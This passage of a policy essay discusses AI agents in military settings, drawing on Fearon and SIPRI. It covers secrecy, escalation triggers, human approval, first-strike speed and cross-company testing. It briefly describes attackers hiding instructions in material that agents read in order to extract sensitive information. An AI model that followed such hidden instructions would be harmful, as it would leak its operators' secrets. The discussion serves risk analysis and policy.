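Secrecy matters more in these settings than in a dispute over a shared program. Fearon notes that states rarely publish their war plans, because an opponent that knew them would do better in the war and therefore in the talks before it. SIPRI warns that attackers may trick agents into revealing sensitive information, for example by hiding instructions in the material the agents read. An agent that readily explains its goals would work well with others in Anthropic's experiment but would be a serious liability in a military network.

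But if a defensive agent's operator keeps everything secret, including what would trigger a counterattack, an opponent may trigger one by accident. A state could publish the triggers and keep its methods secret. It would still have to convince opponents that the triggers were real, since a state might exaggerate its readiness to retaliate to deter attacks.

SIPRI recommends human oversight and procedures for managing escalation, but Fearon's analysis shows why a state may hesitate to adopt them alone. If agents attack faster than people can respond, the side that strikes first may gain a large advantage. Requiring human approval on both sides would reduce the danger, but a state that waits for approval is exposed if its opponent doesn't. Each state may want the other to slow down while its own agents stay fast. Sharing information about the agents wouldn't solve this unless the states could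 also verify and enforce a joint limit.

SIPRI notes that AI companies mostly test their own agents separately, and that no framework requires or helps them to test how agents from different companies interact. It proposes secure, neutral environments for such tests. Opposing armed forces would have good reason to keep their real agents out, because a test could reveal weaknesses that an enemy could exploit. They could instead start with civilian agents, or test only a shared protocol for avoiding accidents.

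Governments have begun to discuss some of these questions. China and the United States held a presidential summit on AI in September 2026, and SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) offers recommendations for the talks that follow. A hotline between governments could help them explain an incident, but it might be too slow to stop two agents that were already attacking each other, so the agents would also need limits that take effect before officials can talk.

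SIPRI also stresses that states can choose not to deploy agents in areas such as defence and critical infrastructure. That choice is easier to justify when a state can protect itself by other means, and harder when its opponent's agents would act too quickly for people to respond.
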